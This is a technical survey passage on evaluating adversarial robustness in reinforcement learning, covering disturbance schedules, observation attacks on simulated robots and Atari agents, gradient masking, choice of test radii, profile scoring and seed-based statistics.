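Ayabe and colleagues matched the average exposure to disturbance between two training schedules for three simulated robots. They pre-trained agents for 5 million steps on expert recordings, then trained them further with disturbed motor commands. The disturbance multiplied a command by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 on Hopper and HalfCheetah and between 0.5 and 1.5 on Ant. Its maximum size stayed fixed, while the probability q of applying it at a given step varied.

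One schedule kept q constant, at 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for the other two robots. A second raised it steadily. The third, adaptive schedule tested the agent at intervals and updated q by

new q = q + k × (change in the smoothed test score)

where k is a step size. As long as q stays between 0 and 1, these changes add up to k times the total improvement since the start. The adaptive q therefore depends only on the current smoothed score and stops rising when the agent stops improving.

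To isolate the effect of adapting, Ayabe and colleagues chose the linear schedule's final q so that both schedules had the same average exposure over 3 million steps. The scores below are averages over five training runs, and the attack disturbs every step.

| Robot and test | Constant, 1 million steps | Linear, 2 million | Adaptive, 2 million | Linear, 3 million | Adaptive, 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
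| Hopper, no attack | 84.3 | 86.8 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| Hopper, attack | 83.5 | 85.2 | 88.2 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
| HalfCheetah, no attack | 89.7 | 91.9 | 93.8 | 88.7 | 93.0 |
| HalfCheetah, attack | 55.3 | 72.4 | 69.2 | 76.4 | 75.1 |
| Ant, no attack | 130.0 | 130.5 | 131.0 | 123.7 | 130.8 |
| Ant, attack | 91.6 | 104.2 | 115.7 | 117.7 | 118.5 |

When average exposure was equal at 3 million steps, the two schedules differed by at most 2.4 points under attack. With no attack, the adaptive agents did better by 21.0 points on Hopper, 4.3 on HalfCheetah and 7.1 on Ant. Adapting q may therefore have protected nominal performance, but it made little difference to robustness.

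Even the nominal advantage is uncertain. At 2 million steps, the linear agent was ahead on Hopper, and the schedules were within two points of each other on the other robots. The adaptive agent's Hopper score went from 100.2 at 1 million steps to 75.0 and then 97.5, so the result depends heavily on when training stops.

Methods with the same average exposure can still differ in their exposure at the end of training. If a linear schedule starts at zero, its final q is twice its average. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the linear agents' decline in nominal performance to a memory increasingly filled with disturbed steps. A preset schedule that levelled off earlier might have avoided the decline without measuring the agent's performance. Training an agent with the q values recorded from a separate adaptive run would test this.

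The match holds only over the full run. A linear schedule that starts at zero delivers a ninth of its disturbances in the first third of training. At 1 million steps, the linear Hopper agent scored 30.7 under attack and the adaptive one 87.9, but much of that gap may be because the linear agent had faced few disturbances by then.

The constant and adaptive schedules differed in both exposure and training length. On HalfCheetah, the constant schedule scored 55.3 under attack after 1 million steps, while the adaptive schedule scored 75.1 after 3 million. The adaptive agent had scored 63.4 after 1 million steps, so more than half of the gap arose during its extra 2 million steps.

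Matching exposure can also conflict with equal tuning. Ayabe and colleagues chose the adaptive schedule's two parameters for the best average score over the same three conditions they used in the final test (no disturbance, random disturbances and the attack). They set the linear schedule's final q to match exposure, which may not be its best value for performance. A full comparison therefore needs two versions of each baseline, one tuned freely to test whether the adaptive method performs better and one with matched exposure to help explain why.

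## Choosing the attacks for the test

The test radius only caps the size of a perturbation, and most of a random perturbation's length lies in harmless directions. In 17 dimensions, a random perturbation of length 0.3 typically moves the observation only about 0.07 along the most damaging line, and half the time that movement is in the harmless direction. A well-aimed perturbation of length 0.1 moves the observation the full 0.1 in the damaging direction, so it usually does more harm at a third of the radius.

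Apart from sampling error, an agent's return under any one attack is an upper bound on its worst-case return at that radius. If the test finds nearly the worst attack against one agent but only a weak attack against another, the second agent can look more robust even when it isn't.

### Attacks that treat each step separately

The attack that needs the least compute picks a random direction, but its versions differ in strength. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) moved every coordinate up or down by the full radius and chose only the signs at random. This reduced the return of the ordinary Hopper agent trained by Zhang and colleagues to 2,101. Zhang and colleagues' own random attack had reduced it only to 2,915 at the same radius, perhaps because many of its perturbations stayed well inside the ball.

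A one-step gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates how a loss changes with each coordinate of the observation o, and moves each coordinate by the full radius in the direction that increases the loss L:

false observation = o + ε × sign(∇L(o))

For an agent with discrete actions, the loss is usually high when the agent is unlikely to choose its preferred action. A single-step gradient attack computes only one gradient, but it assumes that the network is roughly linear, which is less accurate at larger radii. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. The library by Mohan and colleagues uses ten steps of a tenth of the radius by default. With these settings, if the attack starts from the true observation, a coordinate reaches the edge of a max-norm ball only if its gradient has the same sign at all ten steps.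 Larger steps avoid this restriction, provided that any point outside the ball is projected back onto it.

Another gradient method is the maximal action difference (MAD) attack by Zhang and colleagues, which pushes the agent's action as far as possible from its usual one, whether or not the new action is worse. It cut the ordinary Humanoid agent's return from 5,271 to 1,140 but had almost no effect on Walker2d, where the return fell from 4,620 to 4,469.

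Critic-based attacks do consider whether the new action is worse. They use a critic Q(s, a), which estimates the return after action a in state s, and search for the false observation ŝ that minimises

Q(s, π(ŝ))

The true state s stays fixed, because only the agent's action changes. Zhang and colleagues noticed that an earlier version of the attack put the false observation in both places, so it rated the action in a state the agent was not in. Correcting this made the attack more successful.

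Sun and colleagues prove that each of these gradient-based and critic-based attacks can miss the worst attack, because none of them plans ahead. In the earlier example with a bridge and two detours, an attack that makes the agent's favourite action less likely steers the agent away from the bridge and onto a detour. A well-trained agent can still earn 70 on the short detour. An attacker that plans ahead lets the agent step onto the bridge and attacks it there, where even the best policy earns only 20.

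### Learned attackers

Robust SARSA (RS), also by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the critic from training with a new one, learned by watching the finished agent act. The loss for each observed step is

[ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ × max [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and the maximum covers actions â close to a. The first term is the usual prediction error. The second, with weight λ, penalises a critic whose estimate jumps when the action barely changes, since such jumps point the attack in meaningless directions. On the ordinary Hopper agent, RS left a return of 779, compared with 1,799 for an attack that used the agent's own value network. RS still doesn't plan ahead, since its critic assumes that nobody attacks the later steps.

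SA-RL does plan ahead. It is the learned adversary from SA-ATLA, but trained against a fixed agent. It needs no access to the agent's network, but it has to choose a value for every coordinate of the observation, which means 111 values for the simulated robot Ant and thousands for an Atari image.

PA-AD, by Sun and colleagues, is the adversary from PA-ATLA. It learns to choose only the harmful action, and a gradient search finds a false observation to induce that action. This leaves the adversary less to learn, since on Ant it chooses eight numbers instead of 111. The attacker needs access to the agent's network to run the search.

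The table shows the returns of ordinary PPO agents in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

| Robot and radius | No attack | Random | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

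The gap between attacks was even wider in Atari games. At a radius of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness level, PA-AD reduced a DQN agent's Pong score from 21 to −21, while random perturbations had no effect.

Learned attackers can also target the environment's dynamics. Schott and colleagues describe RARL, in which an adversary learns to apply disturbances that reduce the agent's return.

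### Perturbations linked over time

All the attacks so far can reverse direction completely from one step to the next, but many real sensor errors, such as drift, change slowly. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, formally introduced attacks that limit this change. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, a training method for agents with safety limits, use a version in which the limit itself grows:

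‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ cₜ, where cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖

Here pₜ is the perturbation at step t, cₜ is the largest allowed change and α is a number between 0 and 1. If the radius is 0.1, c starts at 0.01 and α is 0.1, an attacker that always makes the largest allowed change reaches the full radius at step 6. By step 24, c is above 0.2. Two perturbations in a ball of radius 0.1 can't be more than 0.2 apart, so c no longer restricts the attacker. For most of a 1,000-step episode, this would be an ordinary attack, so a test of slow drift should keep c constant.

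Linking the perturbations only removes options from the attacker, so at the same radius the strongest linked attack can't do more harm than the strongest unlinked one. If a linked attack does more harm in a test, the unlinked attack was poorly optimised.

Linked attacks are still useful because they can expose defences that rely on errors cancelling out. Mohan and colleagues found that averaging the last three observations was a consistently strong defence, but their attacks choose each perturbation separately. Averaging three observations shrinks an error that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 to a magnitude of 0.033, but leaves a constant error of 0.1 unchanged. The simplest linked test is therefore to hold one perturbation constant for a whole episode and try several directions. A learned version needs the previous perturbation as an input, because that perturbation determines which ones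 the attacker can choose next.

### Errors that favour one agent

An agent has an advantage if the test uses only the attack it trained against. Sun and colleagues compared Hopper agents trained by ATLA, which uses SA-RL attackers, with agents trained by PA-ATLA, which uses PA-AD attackers.

| Agent | Return under SA-RL | Return under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,529 | 2,521 |

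Each agent wins when the test uses the attacker it trained against. Scores can vary greatly between attacks. On Ant, the ATLA agent earned 3,765 under SA-RL and only 220 under PA-AD. When both radius baselines train with the same gradient attack, testing with that attack favours both over an agent trained some other way. It may also favour the fixed-radius agent over the random-radius agent at the fixed training radius, because the fixed-radius agent trained against exactly that attack.

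A second error is to compute the attack against one agent and use it on another. If an experimenter trains attackers against the fixed-radius agent and reuses them on the random-radius agent, the attacks target the fixed-radius agent's weaknesses. Reusing only the attacker's hyperparameters causes a milder version of this problem. In their paper on importance sampling, Andam and colleagues found that the settings that produce the strongest attackers against one agent are often ineffective against another.

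The experimenter should therefore run the same search over attacker settings separately for each agent. Running each agent's attackers on the other agents as well then takes little extra compute. Any perturbation inside the ball is legitimate, so if an attacker developed for another agent does more harm than the agent's own attackers, its result counts.

The third error is to train an attacker at one radius and use it at others. This is easy to do by accident, because a program that scales the attacker's output by the radius will run at any radius. Sun and colleagues point out that the behaviours an attacker can cause depend on both the agent and the radius. For example, an attacker trained at 0.2 may have learned to make a robot fall in a way that perturbations of 0.05 can't cause, even though a different strategy would have worked at 0.05.

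Reusing attackers trained at one radius makes returns look too high at every other radius. If the fixed-radius agent also trained at that radius, the test may understate how much worse this agent does at other radii. Training new attackers for each radius avoids the problem but takes a lot of compute. It takes less to run the full search at one radius and retrain the 20 strongest settings at the others, along with some random ones in case different settings work better there.

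### Signs of a failed attack

An attack can also fail because the agent's gradients are misleading, in which case the agent scores well under gradient attacks without being robust. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warned that much of the reported progress on robust image classifiers was illusory for this kind of reason. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three types of misleading gradient: those that are missing or incorrect, those that depend on random choices at test time, and those that are too small or too large to use.

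In the results by Zhang and colleagues, for example, a regularised Hopper agent earned 3,523 with no attack, 3,080 under random perturbations and 3,665 under the critic-based attack. The critic-based attack is meant to find a harmful direction, but it did less harm than the random perturbations, so its result is almost no evidence of robustness. RS reduced the same agent's return to 1,403.

Learned attackers can fail too. In the Pong test above, SA-RL left the DQN agent with 20 points, while a one-step gradient attack reduced its score to −10. Sun and colleagues found that SA-RL had not converged to a good attacker within the available training steps.

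The table lists these signs together with others, some of them from *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), a paper on image classifiers.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A random direction does more harm than a gradient attack | Misleading gradients or a poor critic |
| One gradient step does more harm than many small ones | Misleading gradients or badly chosen steps |
| A learned attacker does less harm than a gradient attack | Too little training or poor attacker settings |
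| An attacker trained on another agent does more harm than the agent's own | The agent's own attacker failed |
| The return rises as the radius grows | The attack at the larger radius failed |
| The return stays high at a very large radius | Misleading gradients, or an agent that ignores its observations |

Passing such checks does not prove that the attack worked. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes image classifiers with random noise inside the network. The noise improved accuracy under both one-step and ten-step gradient attacks, and the usual checklist did not reveal a problem. But when the attack averaged its gradients over many draws of the noise, the classifiers with noise did worse than those without it. Attacks on agents with any randomness in their networks should average gradients in the same way. SA-RL is a useful second check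 because it doesn't use the agent's gradients.

### The evaluation by Andam and colleagues

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published an unusually thorough test of eight training methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d at the standard radii. They trained every attacker separately against each agent.

| Attack | Settings | Attackers (three seeds per setting) | CPU-hours per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
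| RS | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |
| Total | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 |

Testing the 24 agents in the final comparison took about 33,000 CPU-hours, or three weeks on a 64-core machine. Earlier studies used far fewer attackers, such as 30, 50 or 216 per agent, and a small set can miss the strongest attack. Sun and colleagues tried 216 SA-RL settings against a Walker2d agent. Only one brought its return below 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. A random sample of 30 of those settings would have had a 14% chance of including the strongest one.

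No single type of attack was the strongest against every agent. RS, which needs the least compute, gave the lowest return for 13 of the 24 agents, SA-RL for eight and PA-AD for three. This ranking differs from the 2021 ranking on ordinary agents, perhaps because all 24 agents had trained for robustness. Many of the differences between attacks were small, but one Walker2d agent earned 2,667 under RS and 1,603 under PA-AD.

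Andam and colleagues ran each attack for 1,000 episodes and reported the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. This measure reduces noise but can hide rare failures. If a robot scores 5,000 in 80% of episodes and zero in the rest, its mean is 4,000 but its interquartile mean is 5,000.

Before the full test, they kept only agents with good nominal returns and screened them with 40 RS attackers, which take about 16 CPU-hours. Filtering by nominal return can remove agents that are more robust at the expense of some nominal return.

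Reporting the agent that did best under attack, as Andam and colleagues did, also favours methods whose results vary a lot between runs. Suppose one method's agents average a worst-case return of 3,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and another's average 2,800 with a standard deviation of 600. With five agents from each, the best will on average score about 3,230 for the first method and 3,500 for the second. The second method therefore appears better, although a typical agent from the first is better. The reported score may be accurate for the selected agent, but someone who trains a single agent should not expect to match it. For their robustly trained agents, Sun and colleagues instead reported the agent with median robustness out of 21.

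This matters most when the scores are close. On Hopper, five of the eight methods had worst returns between 1,054 and 1,157, so a different selection rule could easily change their order. The selection rule is unlikely to explain the largest differences, such as the one on HalfCheetah, where WocaR-RL had a worst return of −89 on its own and 4,397 with an added penalty for changing actions.

If running every attacker on every retrained agent would take too much compute, researchers comparing radius baselines can run a smaller set of attackers on every agent, report the median and the spread, and run the full set only on the median agent from each method.

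### Perturbations outside the trained family

Robustness to perturbations inside a norm ball may not carry over to other changes. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on images with changes in brightness or contrast, blur, small rotations and shifts, and compression artefacts, none of which depend on the agent. Korkmaz compared ordinary agents with agents trained for robustness using SA-DDQN (a version of SA-DQN) or RADIAL, which limits how much perturbations can change the agent's estimates of action values.

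The ordinary agents did better than the robustly trained ones across a wide range of changes. For example, adding between 3.1 and 20 brightness levels to every pixel made a robustly trained agent's performance collapse almost completely but barely affected an ordinary agent. Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them leaves agents more vulnerable to broad changes such as brightness.

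The finding has several limits. In a separate test on BankHeist and Pong, most of the changes made all three kinds of agent fail almost completely, though Korkmaz had not adjusted the strength of these changes to target the robustly trained agents. Blur in BankHeist was an exception, lowering the ordinary agent's score by 98% and SA-DDQN's by only 0.3%. The brightness shifts are also much larger than the usual training radius of one brightness level, so they differ from the training perturbations in size as well as kind.

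SA-DDQN and RADIAL both add a term to the training loss instead of showing the agent attacked observations, so neither is a radius baseline, and it is an open question whether fixed-radius or random-radius training has the same weakness. A comparison can test this by including an ordinary agent and a few changes of this kind, such as a constant sensor offset or a different friction coefficient for a simulated robot. Results for any change that goes outside the ball need their own column, because they are not evidence about the worst case at the test radius.

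## Testing over a range of radii and scoring the results

Attacking an agent at one test radius measures one point on its robustness profile. Fixed-radius and random-radius agents tend to have profiles of different shapes, so the choice of test radii can decide which type looks better. Venkatesh and colleagues tested several rules for choosing actions, using five radii and two seeds, and which rule scored higher depended on the radius. The rule they label "sound" scored 500, 500, 191, 87 and 30, while the "greedy" one scored 141, 488, 500, 371 and 15.

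### Choosing the test radii

A good set of test radii includes zero, some values between the training radii and some above the maximum radius. The return at zero shows how much nominal performance the agent lost by training for robustness. The values in between keep a fixed-radius agent from scoring higher only because its training radius is also a test radius.

Testing at radii above the maximum shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses when an attack is slightly larger than expected. In their benchmark, Chen and colleagues score two robot tasks only on "out-of-envelope" conditions, with five for a humanoid robot and fourteen for a robot that opens a drawer.

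A rule from image classification can help set the ends of the range. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, started at the largest perturbation that an adversarially trained classifier could handle almost as well as an ordinary classifier handles clean images. They stopped at the smallest perturbation that cut such a classifier's accuracy below 25% or made the images confusing to people. They doubled the size repeatedly between these limits, then picked six of the values.

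For a robot, the lowest non-zero radius could be the largest one at which a fixed-radius agent still earns nearly the full nominal return. The highest could be the radius at which even an agent trained at that radius does little better than a random policy. Most methods score about the same outside these limits, so adding radii there would mainly make the differences between methods look smaller.

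Picking the test radius from early results is risky. Venkatesh and colleagues ran their final ten-seed comparison only at a radius of 0.25, which they chose because one of the agents lost the least clean return there in short pilot runs with two or three seeds. They disclose this, but a radius chosen this way favours that agent.

### Two published sweeps

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, tested agents beyond the limit used in training. Their adversary pushes a simulated pendulum sideways and tries to maximise the ratio

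(expected total cost) / (expected total of the squared force)

where the cost grows as the pendulum leans and the cart drifts. Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it benefits the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. This discourages very large pushes, and the force also has a hard limit of 5 on a double pendulum and 2.5 on a single one.

For the test, Lee and Lee replaced the adversary with a constant force between 0 and 6. The table shows the average cost on the double pendulum over 20 training seeds, where lower is better.

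| Test force | Lee and Lee's method | Best of six baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

The method had a large lead at forces up to 4 but almost none at 6, the only force outside the training limit. The pendulum fell in 8% of episodes at a force of 4 and 78% at 6. As the force increased, the best baseline changed from an agent trained with random pushes to one trained by RARL. On the single pendulum, the new method did worse than both RARL and ordinary DDPG at a force of 6.

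Lee and Lee note that this is "not a worst-case evaluation", because the force doesn't respond to the agent. The baseline trained with random pushes varied both the direction and the size of each push, so it is not a random-radius baseline either.

An earlier sweep has the same limitation. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a set of policies and switched between them at test time according to the rewards received. They compared this method with PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL on four simulated robots while increasing the radius of a random attack. At small radii their method was slightly ahead overall and clearly ahead on Walker2d. At moderate radii its return fell more slowly than the others'. At large radii it kept its lead except on Hopper, where all three methods were nearly equal.

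A random attack is weak evidence of worst-case robustness, though Liu, Deng and colleagues take the result at large radii as a sign that their method gives up little of it. In their main results at the standard radius, an ATLA agent on Walker2d earned 3,927 under random perturbations and 1,224 under PA-AD, a learned attacker. A sweep of random perturbations measures tolerance of noise, so a learned attacker could rank the agents differently.

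### Turning a profile into a score

Suppose an experimenter tests two agents at five radii with a gradient attack that always uses the full radius. The fixed-radius agent was trained at a radius of 0.15. The last row shows the best result at each radius from a grid of fixed-radius agents, including one trained without attacks. All the numbers are invented.

| Test radius | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
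|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-radius agent | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Random-radius agent | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Best specialist | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The winner depends on how the experimenter summarises the profiles.

| Summary | Fixed radius | Random radius | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at 0.15 | 9 | 7 | Fixed |
| Mean over all five radii | 7.2 | 7.6 | Random |
| Area under the profile, divided by 0.20 | 7.5 | 7.69 | Random |
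| Mean from 0.10 up | 7.67 | 6.83 | Fixed |
| Worst value | 6 | 5.5 | Fixed |
| Mean shortfall from the specialist | 1.9 | 1.5 | Random |
| Largest shortfall from the specialist | 4 | 2.5 | Random |

The fixed-radius agent's rising scores overstate its worst-case returns. An attacker with a radius of 0.15 can leave the observation unchanged, which would hold this agent to 6 instead of 9. Replacing each score with the lowest one at that radius or any smaller radius changes the agent's profile to 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and leaves the random-radius agent's profile unchanged. The random-radius agent then has the higher mean, both over all radii (7.6 to 6) and from 0.10 up (6.83 to 6). The fixed-radius agent keeps its lead only at 0.20 and on the worst value. The uncorrected scores still describe how the agents handle perturbations of one exact length, so a report should state which kind of profile it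 shows.

The mean and the area weight the radii differently. On an even grid, the area gives the two end points half weight, so the random-radius agent's lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.19. The difference is larger on an uneven grid, such as the radii of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05 used by Mohan and colleagues. The mean would put 60% of the weight on radii of 0.01 or less, compared with 35% for the area.

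Mohan and colleagues divide the area by the agent's own clean score, which can make a poor agent look robust. Their PPO agent on LunarLander, which they describe as close to a random baseline, scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, where 1 means no loss. They warn against reading this as real robustness. In the invented example, the same calculation gives 1.25 for the fixed-radius agent and 0.85 for the random-radius agent, mostly because the fixed-radius agent does badly without an attack. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling each task's returns between two reference scores that are the same for every method and condition.

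The shortfall from the best specialist shows whether a low return comes from the agent or from the difficulty of the radius. At radius 0.20, the random-radius agent earns 5.5 and the specialist earns only 8, a shortfall of 2.5. Kang and colleagues instead use a ratio for classifiers. They divide a classifier's total accuracy over six sizes by the total for the best adversarially trained classifier at each size. They let the specialist train at a different size from the test size because this sometimes gave better accuracy. A ratio works for accuracies, which run from 0 to 100%, but the difference is safer for agents because returns can be negative.

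*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compares image classifiers with the best specialist for each attack and reports the average and worst ratios. It tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. The models did reasonably well on average, but all of them did worse than random guessing against the worst attack. The benchmark also measures the steepest change in accuracy between attacks of similar strength. A similar measure would show a sudden drop just above the training radius. In the example, the fixed-radius agent loses 3 points between 0.15 and 0.20, and the random-radius agent loses 1.5.

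### Each summary favours one way of training

Random-radius training with a uniform draw aims to maximise the average return under attack over radii from zero to the maximum, and an even grid of test radii over that range estimates the same average. With perfect training, the random-radius agent would therefore be certain to have the highest average of any policy, even before testing. Likewise, a fixed-radius agent trained perfectly at ε would be certain to have the highest return under attack at ε. Worst-case return is lowest at the largest radius in a range, so scoring agents by their lowest return over the range favours an agent trained at that radius.

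Because training is imperfect, an agent can lose even on the summary score that matches its own training objective. *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark that varies the physics of simulated robots, compares domain randomisation with methods that train for the worst case. In the worst environment on Ant, domain randomisation earned 20 on average over ten seeds and M2TD3, a max-min method, earned 2,323. But on Walker, domain randomisation earned 1,318 and RARL, which trains against an adversary, earned only 360. An agent's win on the score that matches the other agent's objective is more informative than a win on the score that matches its own, which mainly shows that its training worked.

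The summary should therefore suit the agent's intended use. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarks, points out that any combined score requires choosing a statistic and weights, which need not be equal. If an operator expects clean observations 80% of the time and each of the other four radii 5% of the time, the fixed-radius agent scores 6.3 and the random-radius agent 8.65. If a deliberate attacker can choose any perturbation up to 0.20, only the return at 0.20 matters. Dropping the two smallest radii reverses the result in the example, so the experimenter should choose the range, the weights and one main score before the test, and publish the full profile alongside the score.

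### Counting seeds, not episodes

These profiles need error bars, and many papers calculate them from the wrong kind of repetition. Testing one agent for more episodes gives a more precise estimate of that agent's return. To learn about a training method, the experimenter has to train several agents. With n training seeds and m test episodes per agent, the variance of the method's average return is

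(variance between seeds) / n + (variance between episodes) / (n × m)

Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 500 between seeds and 800 between episodes. Testing three agents for 50 episodes each gives a standard error of the mean of 296. Raising the number of episodes to 1,000 per agent lowers it only to 289, while training ten agents and keeping 50 episodes each lowers it to 162. Treating the original 150 episodes as independent would give a standard error of about 77.

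*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning in language models, states the rule: "Training seeds are the units of replication." Robustness papers often report the spread over episodes instead. Liu, Deng and colleagues report a reward of 2,248 ± 131 for PA-ATLA on Walker2d under PA-AD, where 131 is the standard deviation across 50 episodes of the median agent. The best of the 21 agents trained with the same settings earned 3,561, ten of those standard deviations higher.

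The word "seed" can also mislead, because it may refer to a training run or a batch of test episodes. Andam and colleagues run 1,000 test episodes, 50 for each of 20 seeds, but all on one selected agent. Mohan and colleagues use three seeds with 40 episodes each, apparently also on one trained agent per algorithm. For comparing training methods, both studies have a sample size of one. The simplest safeguard is to record one number per radius for each trained agent, its return under the strongest attacker found for it, and calculate all statistics from those numbers.

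### Intervals for paired differences

When two methods start from the same checkpoints, the experimenter can pair their agents and subtract one result from the other. The table gives each agent's mean over the five radii for five pairs, and the averages match those in the earlier example.

| Checkpoint | Fixed radius | Random radius | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 6.8 | 6.7 | −0.1 |
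| C | 7.2 | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| D | 7.6 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| E | 8.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 7.2 | 7.6 | 0.4 |

A 95% confidence interval for the average difference is

mean difference ± t × (standard deviation of the differences) / √n

where t depends on the number of pairs and is 2.78 for five. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.4, so the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.9. Treating the ten agents as unrelated would give an interval from −0.7 to 1.5, because the differences between checkpoints would count as noise. Even the paired interval includes zero, so these five pairs don't establish that the random-radius agent is better on the mean.

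Pairing helps only if the results in a pair tend to rise and fall together. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in an economic simulation with 22 shared seeds. For one outcome, the paired interval was a tenth as wide as the independent one. When the correlation is zero, pairing doesn't change the variance, but it leaves fewer degrees of freedom, which raises the critical value of t. Sharma's claim that pairing does no harm in this case therefore holds only for the variance. The correlation has to exceed about 0.58 with three pairs, or 0.14 with ten, before the paired interval is expected to be narrower.

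Giving two runs the same seed doesn't guarantee that they will be correlated. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate random number generators for the agent and the environment, because one extra draw from a shared generator changes every later draw. Random-radius training makes an extra draw for each radius. If that draw comes from the generator that also sets the starting positions, random-radius and fixed-radius training will start their episodes from different positions even with the same seed. The radius should therefore have its own generator.

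### What three or five seeds can show

The table shows how much a small number of seeds limits a comparison. The interval widths assume roughly normal results. The last column gives the lowest p-value that a test can produce when it flips the signs of the paired differences in every possible way, like the test in *Probe with Participation Trophies*.

| Seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations | Chance of missing a failure that affects 5% of runs | Lowest possible p-value |
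|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 86% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 77% | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 60% | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 36% | below 0.001 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 21% | below 0.001 |

With five pairs, this test can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05 even if the same method wins every time. Three or five seeds can still reveal a very large effect, such as an agent that loses nearly all its return in every run, but they can't show whether a difference of 5% or 10% is real unless the runs are unusually consistent.

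The third column is motivated by a problem described in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, where about 5% of DQN training runs on a simple navigation task failed badly. One sample of ten runs contained no failures, and four kinds of interval calculated from it missed the true average. About 20 runs were enough for reliable bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the results many times. Three results allow only ten different resamples, so bootstrapping can't make up for such a small sample. An interquartile mean over seeds would also hide these rare failures.

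Small samples can also make a method look more stable than it is. The same guide reports an attempt to reproduce a published five-run SAC result on HalfCheetah. The reproduction used 30 runs and an exploration phase that the original paper had not mentioned. Its average matched the published one, but its results varied more. The best five of the 30 runs came closer to the published curves.

For two independent groups, the number of seeds needed per method is approximately

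n = 15.7 × (standard deviation between seeds)² / (difference to detect)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same kind of formula to a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes 99. In the paired example, detecting a difference of 0.4 would take nearly 60 independent seeds per method but only about 10 pairs.

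Two methods may differ even when the interval for their difference includes zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a wide interval may only mean that the experimenter had too little compute. On Lee and Lee's single pendulum at a force of 6, their method had an average cost of 34.1 and RARL had 28.5, with standard deviations around 20. Even with 20 seeds per method, the interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 19, so either method could be substantially better.

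### Testing many radii at once

Each extra radius tested adds another chance of a false positive. If two methods are equally good, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of showing at least one difference. Results at neighbouring radii come from the same agents and are usually correlated, which lowers this figure, but not to 5%. With three attacks and two baselines, five radii require 30 comparisons.

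The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so testing five radii lowers it from 0.05 to 0.01. With ten pairs, the correction makes each confidence interval 44% wider. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. If the five p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, four radii show a significant difference without a correction, two with Holm's method and one with Bonferroni.

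Lee and Lee state that they did not correct their tests for multiple comparisons. On the double pendulum, their method's lead over the best baseline is large enough at forces of 0, 2 and 4 that this does not matter, with t-statistics between 4 and 7. The evidence is weakest at a force of 6, the only one beyond the training limit. The t-statistic there is 2.1 (p ≈ 0.04), and the lead would no longer be significant after correcting for just these four forces.

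A comparison of radius baselines can avoid much of this problem by testing only the main score, which gives one number per agent and needs no correction for the number of radii. For claims about individual radii, a sign-flip test can repeatedly flip the signs of the paired differences, keeping each pair's flip the same at all radii, and record the largest t-statistic across radii each time. Comparing the observed statistics with these maxima accounts for the correlation between radii, so the test is usually more likely than Bonferroni to detect a real difference.
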